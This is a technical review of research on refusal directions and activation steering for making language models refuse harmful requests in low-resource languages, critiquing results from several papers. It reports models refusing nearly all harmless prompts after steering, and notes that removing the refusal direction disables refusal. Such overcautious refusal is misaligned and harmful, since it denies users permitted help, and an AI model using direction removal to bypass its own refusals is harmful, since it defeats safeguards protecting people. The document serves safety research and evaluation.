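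PolyRefuse and *Minionese* use very different harmless prompts. PolyRefuse takes them from Alpaca, so it might pair a request to write a defamatory article with a request for tips on staying healthy. Such prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and form as well as harm, so a model that understands little Yoruba might still separate them by topic or phrasing. *Minionese* uses matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same structure and length.

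Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed in English how much this contrast can mislead a probe. They trained probes to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca using activations from a model's last layer. The probes were at least 99% accurate on similar prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. These prompts were harmless, but the probes labelled most of them harmful:

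| Model | Accuracy on original prompts (%) | Accuracy on harmless versions (%) | Accuracy on reworded harmless versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |

Rewording the same harmless requests restored most of the accuracy, which suggests that the probes had learned the style of AdvBench. They had also learned its vocabulary, since they flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on the original task, scoring 84–100% across datasets.

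These results don't show that models lack a representation of harm. A probe trained on prompts that differ in both style and harm can succeed by using style, even if the activations also contain information about harm. The matched pairs in *Minionese* remove most stylistic cues, and the probes still work in the first three tiers. The words that differ, such as "violence" and "peace", are still easy to tell apart, but the matching makes a purely stylistic explanation unlikely in languages such as Korean and Hindi.

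*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives further evidence for some of these languages. It compares 100 matched pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam in Sarvam-30B. In the middle of the network, the English harm direction was close to the Indic ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But the harmful and harmless averages were 37.4 apart in English and only 22 to 25 apart in the Indic languages, so the model encoded harm less strongly in those languages.

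For Yoruba, the contrast between datasets suggests that much of the separation in PolyRefuse comes from topic and form. Translation errors and the choice of layer could also contribute to the contrast. The prompts in a matched pair differ by only a few words, so one bad translation can erase the difference. The *Minionese* probes failed mainly in late layers, whereas Aziz and colleagues used middle layers, where Yoruba prompts may be easier to separate. Comparing both sets of prompts at the same layer would show how much each factor matters.

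Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited. With Gemma, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and 0.902 on IndoSafety. These results reduce the concern about translation but not the one about style, because the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. Accuracy was lowest for prompts about private data, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. These prompts are worded less directly than requests about weapons, so the classifiers may be relying partly on vocabulary here too.

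Better probes may help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds an instruction to classify the prompt, then reads the activations. The resulting probes transferred better to benchmarks that control for superficial cues, though the paper doesn't claim that they detect harmfulness itself.

### Which explanation fits which languages

Refusal rates themselves give a rough test. If scores have only shifted down, a model should refuse fewer harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones. If the two groups overlap, it should refuse them at similar rates. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the two refusal rates imply an AUC:

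$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{z_H - z_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $z_H$ and $z_N$ are the points on a standard bell curve that have the harmful and harmless refusal rates below them. Applied to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues report, the formula gives:

| Model and language | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 92.7 | 0.4 | 0.998 |
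| Llama, Swahili | 38.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, Burmese | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| Llama, Burmese | 40.2 | 8.0 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.47 |

Lower scores explain the results for Llama in Swahili and Gemma in Burmese fairly well, since both models answer many more harmful requests than in English but seldom refuse harmless ones. The same explanation fits the Indic languages in Sarvam-30B, as well as Korean and Thai. In Korean and Thai, the models still refuse most harmful requests, and subtracting the jailbreak vector made them refuse most of the ones they had answered.

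A downward shift can't explain the Qwen2.5-7B result in Yoruba, because it would reduce refusals of harmless prompts too. Weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts fits that result better, and it also fits the near-chance result in *Minionese*. It is also the most likely explanation for Guaraní, which has negative silhouette scores, and perhaps for Bashkir and Tajik, although the evidence for those two comes from one layer of one model.

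Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. If the score alone decided refusal, the implied AUC should roughly match the AUC inside the model. The implied AUC is 0.47, but Aziz and colleagues report that the AUC inside the model is far above chance in every low-resource language. Some of Qwen's few refusals may have occurred because it didn't understand the prompt, which would lower the implied AUC for reasons unrelated to harm. Or the later layers may fail to turn the score into a refusal. The conditional steering results support this second explanation, since Qwen often answered prompts that the classifier had labelled harmful even after the researchers added the direction.

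*Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes one way that later layers could differ between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. In a middle layer, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm were the same in English and each Indic language. In the last layer, at most two were the same, about what chance would give. But the harm signal is also about 50–70% stronger in English, and either the weaker signal or the different experts could reduce refusal in Indic languages. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the safety gap isn't a failure of detection.

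### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two interventions on matched prompts, with translations checked by native speakers, could distinguish these explanations. The first would add the same amount to every prompt's score in a language, enough to raise the average score of all its prompts to the English average. This gives the model no information about which prompts are harmful. The second would raise or lower each prompt's score to that of its own English original:

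$$h'(x) = h(x) + \left(s(x_{\text{English}}) - s(x)\right) v$$

This does supply the missing information, because the English score already reflects whether the model considers the prompt harmful. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same addition for every prompt | Each prompt given its English score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are in the right order but too low | refuses mostly harmful prompts | refuses mostly harmful prompts |
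| Harmful and harmless scores overlap | refuses both kinds at similar rates | refuses mostly harmful prompts |
| Later layers don't turn the score into refusal | refuses few prompts of either kind | refuses few prompts of either kind |

If a model represents harm in another language at a wide angle to the refusal direction, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts along that direction would overlap. This test would therefore not distinguish that case from one in which the representations themselves overlap. A probe trained in that language would distinguish them, because it would still detect harm in the first case.

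In the closest existing test, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* took Indic prompts that Sarvam-30B had answered and added a fixed amount of the harm direction at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful prompts. For these five languages, the activations contained enough information to refuse selectively, and strengthening the signal was enough to make the model act on it in most cases. The same test would be more informative in Yoruba or Bashkir, where the evidence for a usable harm signal is weakest.

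## Adding the direction to every prompt

Adding the refusal direction lets researchers test requests that a model already answers, which removing it can't do. In Tajik, Qwen2.5-14B answers about 526 of 572 harmful requests. If adding the direction makes the model refuse them, the direction is sufficient for refusal in Tajik, as Arditi and colleagues showed for English. Addition is also the simplest repair to try, because a developer can compute a vector from English prompts and add it to every prompt while the model runs, without collecting any Tajik data.

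Wang and colleagues added directions from English, German and Thai prompts, each at one layer and at every token position. Compliance with harmful requests fell in every language, and to nearly zero in most, whichever language the direction came from. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B answered no harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, in which it still answered 28% of harmful requests, down from 58%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to induce refusal in a language where safety alignment doesn't exist.

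Gemma's zeros are limited evidence that adding the direction works, because the model had answered under 8% of harmful requests in every language but Yoruba before the addition. The addition stopped about 170 answers in Yoruba, more than in any other language, even though it seemed to fail there. In Korean, the next-weakest language, Gemma had answered only about 45 requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B provide better evidence that the addition works in languages other than Yoruba, because they had answered more than a fifth of the requests in Japanese and Korean.

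Ivanova added the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B and found a similar split between languages. The table shows her results next to the Yoruba result for Gemma. The last two columns are calculated from the compliance rates.

| Model and language | Answered before (%) | Answered after (%) | Share of answers stopped (%) | Estimated shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 96 | 1.6 |
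| Qwen2.5-14B, Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 53 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Yoruba | 58 | 28 | 52 | 0.8 |

The estimated shift is how far the addition must have moved the prompts' scores to produce the change in compliance. It assumes that scores are bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the model refuses above a fixed threshold. If $c$ is the compliance rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it, then

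$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma} = \Phi^{-1}(1 - c_{\text{after}}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - c_{\text{before}})$$

For Tajik, this is $\Phi^{-1}(0.57) - \Phi^{-1}(0.08)$, or about 1.6.

Compliance fell by more percentage points in Tajik than in Bashkir or Belarusian, and the estimated shifts are about the same size in all three. These results suggest that the direction works about as well in Tajik as in Belarusian. They also suggest that compliance ended near zero only in Belarusian, of these two languages, because its prompts started close to the threshold while the Tajik prompts started far below it. Ivanova instead describes the effect as weakest in Tajik and suggests that the English direction has limited effect on languages that the model represents differently from English.

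If that is right, doubling the addition should bring refusal to about 95% in both Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova reports only one strength, so we can't confirm this from her results. The estimate also depends on the tails of the bell curve. Rounding alone could put the Belarusian shift anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.9, and the real scores may not follow a bell curve.

### How much to add

Aziz and colleagues multiplied the direction pooled from ten high-resource languages by values from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25, and counted refusals of harmful prompts at each step. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal peaked at larger multipliers for language groups with less text. One would expect this if harmful prompts in those languages have lower scores and so need a larger addition to reach the threshold. The best multiplier also varied by model and language group in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

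Refusal peaks and then falls as the addition grows, which suggests a limit to the method. A large addition can push a real model's activations so far from their usual range that its replies become incoherent. The judge counts most garbled replies as non-refusals, so the measured refusal rate could then fall, whereas in the simplified picture a larger addition can only produce more refusals. Doubling the addition in Tajik might therefore damage the output before it produced the missing refusals.

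The same researchers also tested one fixed steering strength on the IndoSafety prompts, which native speakers wrote or edited. They set the strength to the distance between the lower quartile of scores for harmless prompts and the upper quartile for harmful prompts in high-resource languages. This is more than enough to move a typical harmless English prompt into the harmful range. Adding the direction at this strength to every harmful prompt raised refusal from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama.

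Addition therefore also works on harmful requests that aren't raw machine translations. But Llama still failed to refuse 38% of them, even though the added vector was longer than the usual distance between harmless and harmful prompts. In Amharic, a classifier picked out harmful prompts and the researchers added the direction to those, but Qwen2.5-7B still didn't refuse 62% of them. Raising the score is therefore not enough to make the models refuse many harmful requests, at least at this strength.

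### The effect on harmless prompts

A push applied to every prompt moves the harmless ones as well. If the model refuses when a score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then after an addition of $\lambda$ it refuses when

$$s(x) + \lambda > \tau, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad s(x) > \tau - \lambda$$

Adding the direction to every prompt therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold. It changes how many prompts the model refuses, but it can't make harmful prompts easier to tell from harmless ones. The AUC stays the same because the prompts keep their order.

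A strong enough addition will make a model refuse nearly everything. Adding the whole difference of means to an average harmless prompt gives

$$\mu_{\text{harmless}} + r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

Adding the direction moves the prompt's activation to the average for harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues used this to show that the addition makes a model refuse harmless English requests. This is good evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, but refusing harmless requests would be a serious fault in a product.

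Wang and colleagues and Ivanova added the direction only to harmful prompts, and the IndoSafety test also used only harmful prompts. A compliance rate of zero could therefore mean that the model refuses only harmful requests, or that it also refuses harmless ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. These experiments show that the English direction can produce refusals in other languages, which is a finding about the model's internals. Determining whether adding the direction repairs the model also requires the false-refusal rate.

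The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured without steering suggest how much the downside of adding the direction could vary. Suppose adding it raises every score by 1.5 standard deviations, close to the shifts estimated for Qwen2.5-14B, and scores are bell-shaped with equal spread.

| Model and language | Harmful refused before (%) | Harmful refused after (%) | Harmless refused before (%) | Harmless refused after (%) |
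|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6 | 89 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 43.5 | 91 | 39.8 | 89 |

The "after" columns are calculations, not experimental results. They show that two repairs could look equally successful on harmful prompts even if one leaves the model usable and the other makes it refuse almost every request in Yoruba.

Choosing a strength is hard for the same reason. A strength chosen for harmful Burmese prompts would bring little benefit in English, where the three models already refuse about 90% or more of harmful prompts, but it could still add false refusals. A developer could detect the language of each prompt and set the strength accordingly, but would then have to handle prompts that mix languages, and would need harmless examples in each language to check for false refusals.

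### Raising scores to a minimum

One way to limit the damage is to leave alone any prompt whose score is already high enough. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, proposes a method of this kind called LSR-Anchoring. It uses a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, and it needs no examples in the target language. If a prompt's score is below a chosen minimum $m$, the method raises it to $m$:

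$$h'(x) = h(x) + \max\left(0,\; m - h(x)^{\top} v\right) v$$

In the invented example from earlier, the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt at (3, 3) scores 4.2. If the minimum score is 6, the method adds 6 − 4.2 = 1.8 units along the direction, which moves the prompt to (4.08, 4.44). A harmful prompt that already scores 6.4 stays where it is.

The rule keeps prompts with high scores from being pushed too far, but those are mostly the harmful ones. A harmless prompt with a score of 1.4 gets 4.6 units, while the harmful prompt at 4.2 gets only 1.8, and both end up at exactly 6. Plain addition keeps prompts in the same order along the direction, whereas LSR-Anchoring raises every prompt below the minimum to the same score. If the score alone decided refusal, the model would refuse all of these prompts or none of them. If it refuses only some, later layers must be using other information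 in the activation.

Faruna tested the method on four models with about 100 harmful prompts per language and 50 harmless ones. The best result was for Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers, on Mistral-7B. Refusal of harmful prompts rose by 75 percentage points, and the model refused three of the 50 harmless prompts (6%). With so few harmless prompts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 16%. Even then, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts would be hard to explain if refusal depended only on the score at this layer. In Yoruba, the same model's refusal rate rose by only 25 points.

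Llama-3-8B reacted very differently. Its refusal of harmful Igala prompts rose by 81 percentage points, but it also refused every harmless Igala prompt. In the other five languages, it refused 96% to 100% of harmless prompts. One would expect this failure from giving harmful and harmless prompts the same high score, and a test on harmful prompts alone would have missed it.

To avoid it, Faruna replaced the difference of means with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, chosen because it was strongly active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. With this feature, the gains on Llama-3-8B were 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba. The idea is reasonable, since a single feature might well carry less unrelated content than a difference of means. But Faruna doesn't measure how many harmless prompts this version refuses, and instead infers that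 false refusals can't be a problem because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions is below 1.

The inference fails on the paper's own data. In Hausa on Qwen2.5-7B, the original version of the method had a divergence of only 0.49, yet the model refused half of the harmless prompts. Two of the best single-feature results also have divergences above 1 (1.35 for Igala and 2.35 for Igbo). We still do not know how selective the single-feature version is.

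### How far to trust the gains

Many of the smaller models' apparent refusals were statements that the model hadn't understood the language. An annotator read 128 replies and separated these statements from genuine refusals. On the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the statements outnumbered the genuine refusals, so Faruna calls the gains on these models upper bounds. If that pattern holds for Igala on Mistral-7B, less than half of the 75-point rise may be genuine refusals. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and is told that the model doesn't understand still gets no help, but the model hasn't become able to tell when to refuse. Because only one person labelled the replies, we don't know how often a second annotator would agree.

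Llama-3.1-70B did much better in this audit. Of the replies flagged as refusals, 92% were genuine in Yoruba and 84% in Igala, and most of them named the harm. The refusal rate rose by 100 points in both languages. But the paper doesn't report a false-refusal rate for this model either, and a model that refused everything would show the same rise. The paper infers from "near-zero" divergences that the model kept its abilities, but the values it lists range from 2.58 to 3.53, all above its own limit of 2.5.

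The most complete results are for Qwen2.5-7B, for which Faruna reports harmful and harmless prompts at several strengths. At the strongest setting, they work out as follows:

| Language | Harmful refused before (%) | Harmful refused after (%) | Harmless refused after (%) | Selectivity after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
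| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Refusal rises most in Hausa, but there the model refuses harmless prompts nearly as often as harmful ones. The abstract's claim that false refusals on Qwen stay below 8% holds here only for Igala and Arabic. The improvements in Igala and Igbo look real, subject to the doubt about what counted as a refusal.

These results also contradict the paper's rule that steering is effective where the unsteered model already refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful prompts. Unsteered Qwen refused only 2% of them in Igala and 4% in Hausa, yet those languages had the largest gains. Arabic, at 11%, is inside the range, but refusal there fell. Faruna attributes failures at low starting rates to a ceiling effect, but a low starting rate leaves more room for refusal to rise.

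Some of the figures for Llama-3-8B are inconsistent, because they imply refusal rates above 100%. In Igbo, the model reportedly refused 30% of harmful prompts before steering, and steering added 80 percentage points, for a total of 110%. The totals for Swahili and Hausa are 108% and 104%. The starting rates and the gains may come from different runs. The individual numbers for this model deserve little weight, but the near-total refusal of harmless prompts is too large to be explained by a small error in the figures.

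### Does steering fail in Arabic?

Faruna reports that steering with the English direction reduces refusal in Arabic on every model and at every strength, and warns developers not to use it for Arabic. The proposed cause is that Arabic safety representations lie in a different region of activation space. If this were true, Arabic would be an important exception to the evidence that well-resourced languages share a refusal direction.

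The Llama-3 results can't support the claim by themselves, because a model that already refuses most Arabic requests has little room to improve. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* acknowledges this in its conference abstract, which gives Llama-3 a starting refusal rate of 80–90%. It argues that the cause must be geometric because steering also fails on Qwen2.5-7B, which starts at only 11%. The case for an Arabic exception therefore depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B's low starting rate.

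Other studies of the same model report much higher refusal rates. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B answered 16.3% of harmful Arabic requests, which implies a refusal rate of about 84%. Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% with another judge, and about 87% and 94% with two further classifiers. Faruna's prompts differ from those in the other studies, but they ask about weapons, fraud, drugs and cybercrime, the sort of requests that chat models refuse most readily. The difference in prompts therefore seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

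The most likely cause is the way the paper counted refusals, which it doesn't explain. If it searched for stock phrases and the list lacked Qwen's usual Arabic wording, it would have missed most refusals and produced a low starting rate. Steering could then have changed the wording of the refusals that did match the list, making the rate appear to fall. The manual audit wouldn't reveal the missed refusals, because it only checks whether the replies flagged as refusals are genuine.

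The text-generation settings may have contributed. Faruna used a repetition penalty of 2.5, where 1 means no penalty. That is very strong, and it could garble replies in any language whose words the model builds from a few recurring tokens. A garbled refusal is hard for a phrase list or a classifier to recognise.

The paper's geometric evidence doesn't single out Arabic either. Faruna compared the average activation of harmful English prompts with that of harmful prompts in each language, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. On Llama-3-8B, Arabic scored 0.90, but Yoruba and Swahili both scored 0.95, and the paper reports gains in both of those languages. The measure also compares whole activations rather than refusal directions, so it includes differences between the languages that have nothing to do with harm. The paper's appendix also lists an exception to the claim that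 steering always reduces refusal in Arabic, a rise of 21 points on Llama-3-8B. That rise isn't good evidence for steering, since the model also refused 96% of harmless prompts and the total again exceeds 100%.

There is some direct evidence that an English vector can increase refusal in Arabic. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) wrote a safety vector from English prompts into the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and refusal of harmful Arabic requests rose from 71.8% to 86.7%. A vector from Arabic prompts raised it to 84.7%. These figures come from one model, and the vectors were not added at run time. The paper also notes that the strength of transfer varies between models. Wang and colleagues did add directions at run time in 14 languages, including Arabic, and they describe only Yoruba as resistant.

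The claim that Arabic can't be steered is probably wrong for these models, and the 11% starting rate is probably a measurement error. Faruna has released the code and prompts, so another researcher could easily settle this by turning off the repetition penalty, running the Arabic prompts through Qwen2.5-7B with and without steering, and having Arabic speakers read the replies.

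## Steering only the prompts judged harmful

Adding the refusal direction to every prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests too, as Faruna found with Llama-3-8B. Conditional steering tries to avoid this by running a classifier on each prompt's activation and steering only if the prompt is judged harmful. Aziz and colleagues built such a method for low-resource languages. They had found that a direction from high-resource languages still ranks most harmful prompts above harmless ones in these languages, but with lower scores. They therefore kept the direction and used a few examples from each language to reset the threshold.

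### Building the classifier

The researchers start with 200 harmful and 200 harmless PolyRefuse prompts in each of ten high-resource languages, 4,000 prompts in all. For each language, they compute the difference of means at the final token of one middle layer and scale it to length one. They then find ten perpendicular directions that span the same space as these ten vectors (by a singular value decomposition) and put them in the columns of a matrix $B$. Projecting a prompt's activation onto these directions gives ten numbers:

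$$z(x) = B^{\top} h(x)$$

This step reduces the activation in Llama-3.1-8B from 4,096 numbers to ten. It keeps every difference between the languages' directions, because ten vectors span at most ten dimensions.

After putting the ten numbers on a common scale, the researchers fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

$$g(x) = w^{\top} z(x) + c$$

Training chooses the weights so that $g$ is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. If $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the classifier labels the prompt harmful.

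Every step here is linear, so $g$ is a projection onto a single direction plus a constant. Unlike the plain difference of means, training can pick the direction within the ten-dimensional space that best separates the two groups. Aziz and colleagues measured a modest gain in F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. Averaged over the three models and several numbers of target-language examples, F1 was 0.776 with one dimension, 0.807 with eight and 0.810 with ten.

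The method has two versions. One uses only the high-resource prompts, so it needs no data in the target language. The other adds 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, which a developer could obtain by machine translation, as in PolyRefuse. These 64 prompts make up under 2% of the training set, too few to change the weights much, so their main use must be in setting the threshold. The paper is inconsistent about how the threshold is chosen. The text describes choosing the one that gives the best F1 on the target-language examples, but the pseudocode uses the whole training set, where 64 prompts would have little effect. The examples have a large effect on Llama, which is more consistent with the text.

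Examples from a different low-resource language sometimes work nearly as well. With Gemma-2-9B, classifiers calibrated on one such language had an average F1 of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in the others. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama needs examples in the language itself.

### Adding or removing the direction

The classifier's verdict selects one of two changes to the activation, both made at a single layer and along the direction $v$ pooled from the ten languages:

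$$h'(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) + \lambda v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ h(x) - \left(h(x)^{\top} v\right) v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method steers the model towards refusal when a prompt is labelled harmful. When a prompt is labelled harmless, the method removes the part of its activation that lies along the refusal direction, to prevent false refusals.

The strength $\lambda$ comes from the scores of prompts in high-resource languages. It is the upper quartile of the harmful scores (the value that a quarter of them exceed) minus the lower quartile of the harmless scores (the value that a quarter of them fall below):

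$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(\text{harmful}) - Q_{0.25}(\text{harmless})$$

Suppose harmful prompts in high-resource languages have a median score of 8 and an upper quartile of 9, and harmless prompts have a median of 2 and a lower quartile of 1. Then $\lambda$ is 9 − 1 = 8, which is more than the gap of 6 between the medians. A harmful Khmer prompt that scores 4 moves to 12 if the classifier labels it harmful, and to 0 if the classifier labels it harmless. A harmless Khmer prompt that scores 1 moves to 9 if the classifier wrongly labels it harmful, which puts it among the highest-scoring harmful English prompts.

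The push is the same in every language, so nobody has to tune it for Khmer or Amharic. But it is large, so the outcome depends heavily on whether a prompt is judged harmful. If it is, its score typically moves into or above the range of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, and otherwise its score becomes zero.

### CAST and AdaSteer

Aziz and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, CAST, which uses a condition vector to detect harmful prompts and a separate behaviour vector to produce refusals. CAST measures how closely a prompt's activation lines up with the condition vector and compares the result with a threshold. If the prompt counts as harmful, CAST adds the behaviour vector throughout the reply; otherwise it leaves the model alone. In English,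 the open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones without steering. Adding the behaviour vector for every prompt raised these rates to 98.0% and 91.8%. With CAST, they were 83.3% for harmful prompts and 2.4% for harmless ones. The researchers warn that CAST is very sensitive to its settings; suitable thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 in another model, Zephyr.

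Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with amounts calculated for each prompt:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \lambda_r(x)\, v_r + \lambda_c(x)\, v_c$$

The vector $v_r$ pushes towards refusal and $v_c$ towards answering. The amount $\lambda_r$ is larger for prompts that look less like the harmful prompts the model refuses, because such jailbreaks need a bigger push. The amount $\lambda_c$ is meant to be larger for prompts that look harmless, to cancel the push towards refusal. By the paper's formula, $v_c$ lies along the same line as $v_r$, so at each layer AdaSteer moves the activation along that line by a net amount that varies by prompt.

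On a set of 100 AdvBench requests translated into low-resource languages, AdaSteer blocked 100% in Llama-3.1-8B, 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and 86% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 67%, 14% and 1% without steering. CAST blocked 46%, 9% and 4%. But Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested false refusals only on harmless English prompts, so their results can't show whether the steered models also refused harmless requests in those low-resource languages.

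### Selectivity in six languages

Aziz and colleagues tested all three methods in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. The table gives selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six languages. The model averages for CAST and AdaSteer are calculated from the paper's results for each language.

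| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST, same data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| AdaSteer, its own data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Aziz and colleagues, no target examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Aziz and colleagues, 32 per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

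With 32 target-language examples per class, the new method raises average selectivity by about 20 points. It improves on the unsteered model in all 18 combinations of model and language. Refusal of harmful prompts rises from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusal of harmless ones rises only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The paper calls CAST the strongest baseline, at 33.6, but the unsteered models score 34.0. CAST helped Gemma slightly, left Qwen unchanged and made Llama worse. Because CAST gained nothing on average here, the new method's gain over the unsteered models is a more useful measure than its gain over CAST.

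AdaSteer's score of 6.8 is probably too low. It scored 29.4 with the vectors its developers released, so much of the shortfall seems to come from re-estimating them on PolyRefuse. CAST's score may also be too low, because CAST is so sensitive to its settings. Still, even 29.4 is below the unsteered average. The missing test on harmless prompts also matters, because in Amharic AdaSteer made Qwen refuse 71.9% of harmful prompts and 81.6% of harmless ones. This is likely because AdaSteer pushes hardest on prompts with low scores along its refusal direction, and harmless prompts in low-resource languages may score low for the same reason harmful ones do.

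Averages conceal how differently the method works from one language to another. These results are for the version with 32 examples per class:

| Model and language | Harmful refused before (%) | Harmful refused after (%) | Harmless refused before (%) | Harmless refused after (%) | Selectivity before | Selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2 | 96.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
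| Gemma, Yoruba | 66.6 | 90.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen, Khmer | 31.1 | 74.3 | 7.0 | 15.6 | 24.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5 | 87.2 | 39.8 | 48.6 | 3.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Yoruba | 20.8 | 32.7 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4 | 32.2 | 5.4 | 10.4 | −1.0 | 21.8 |

Gemma in Swahili has the best final result, but it was already good at refusing harmful requests and improved by only 8 points. Qwen in Amharic improved by 23 points but still fails to refuse about two-thirds of harmful requests, so it remains unsafe. Qwen in Yoruba has one of the largest gains in the trial, yet it still refuses nearly half of harmless requests, which would make it very frustrating to use.

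All these figures rely on GPT-4o-mini as the judge, because Aziz and colleagues rescored only the unsteered replies with other classifiers. An average gain of 20 points is too large to attribute to chance, but the exact selectivity in a given language could easily change with a different judge.

### When the classifier wrongly says "harmless"

Without target-language examples, the method made Llama less safe than it was with no steering. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell in all six languages, from 32.5% to 24.3% on average. In Khmer it fell from 44.8% to 25.3%, so the steered model answered at least 111 requests that the unsteered model had refused.

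This can happen because the method also removes the direction from prompts that the classifier judges harmless. Researchers use the same operation to disable refusal, so removing the direction from a misjudged harmful prompt can make the model answer a prompt it would have refused. If the method only added the direction, the model might still refuse that prompt. Llama was especially vulnerable because its threshold, set on high-resource prompts, was too high for its low-resource prompts, which scored lower. Correcting the threshold with 32 examples per class raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts to 48.0%.

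The removal had little benefit for Llama to justify this risk. Without target examples, Llama's false refusals fell by less than two points in every language where they fell at all. The removal was more useful for Gemma in Yoruba, where false refusals fell from 30.4% to 19.6% while refusal of harmful prompts rose by about ten points. It is therefore worth using mainly in languages where a model refuses many harmless requests.

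Some harm from removal probably remains even with the target examples. The classifier then mislabelled 9.4% of harmful prompts for Gemma, and Gemma refused only about one in eleven of these after the removal. If it would otherwise have refused them at its usual unsteered rate of 70%, leaving them alone would have saved

$$0.094 \times (0.70 - 0.09) \approx 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points, more than half of Gemma's remaining failures. The true saving is likely to be smaller, because prompts that look harmless to the classifier probably look harmless to the model as well. A cautious developer could leave prompts near the threshold unchanged and remove the direction only from those far below it. Aziz and colleagues didn't test this, although it would need no new data.

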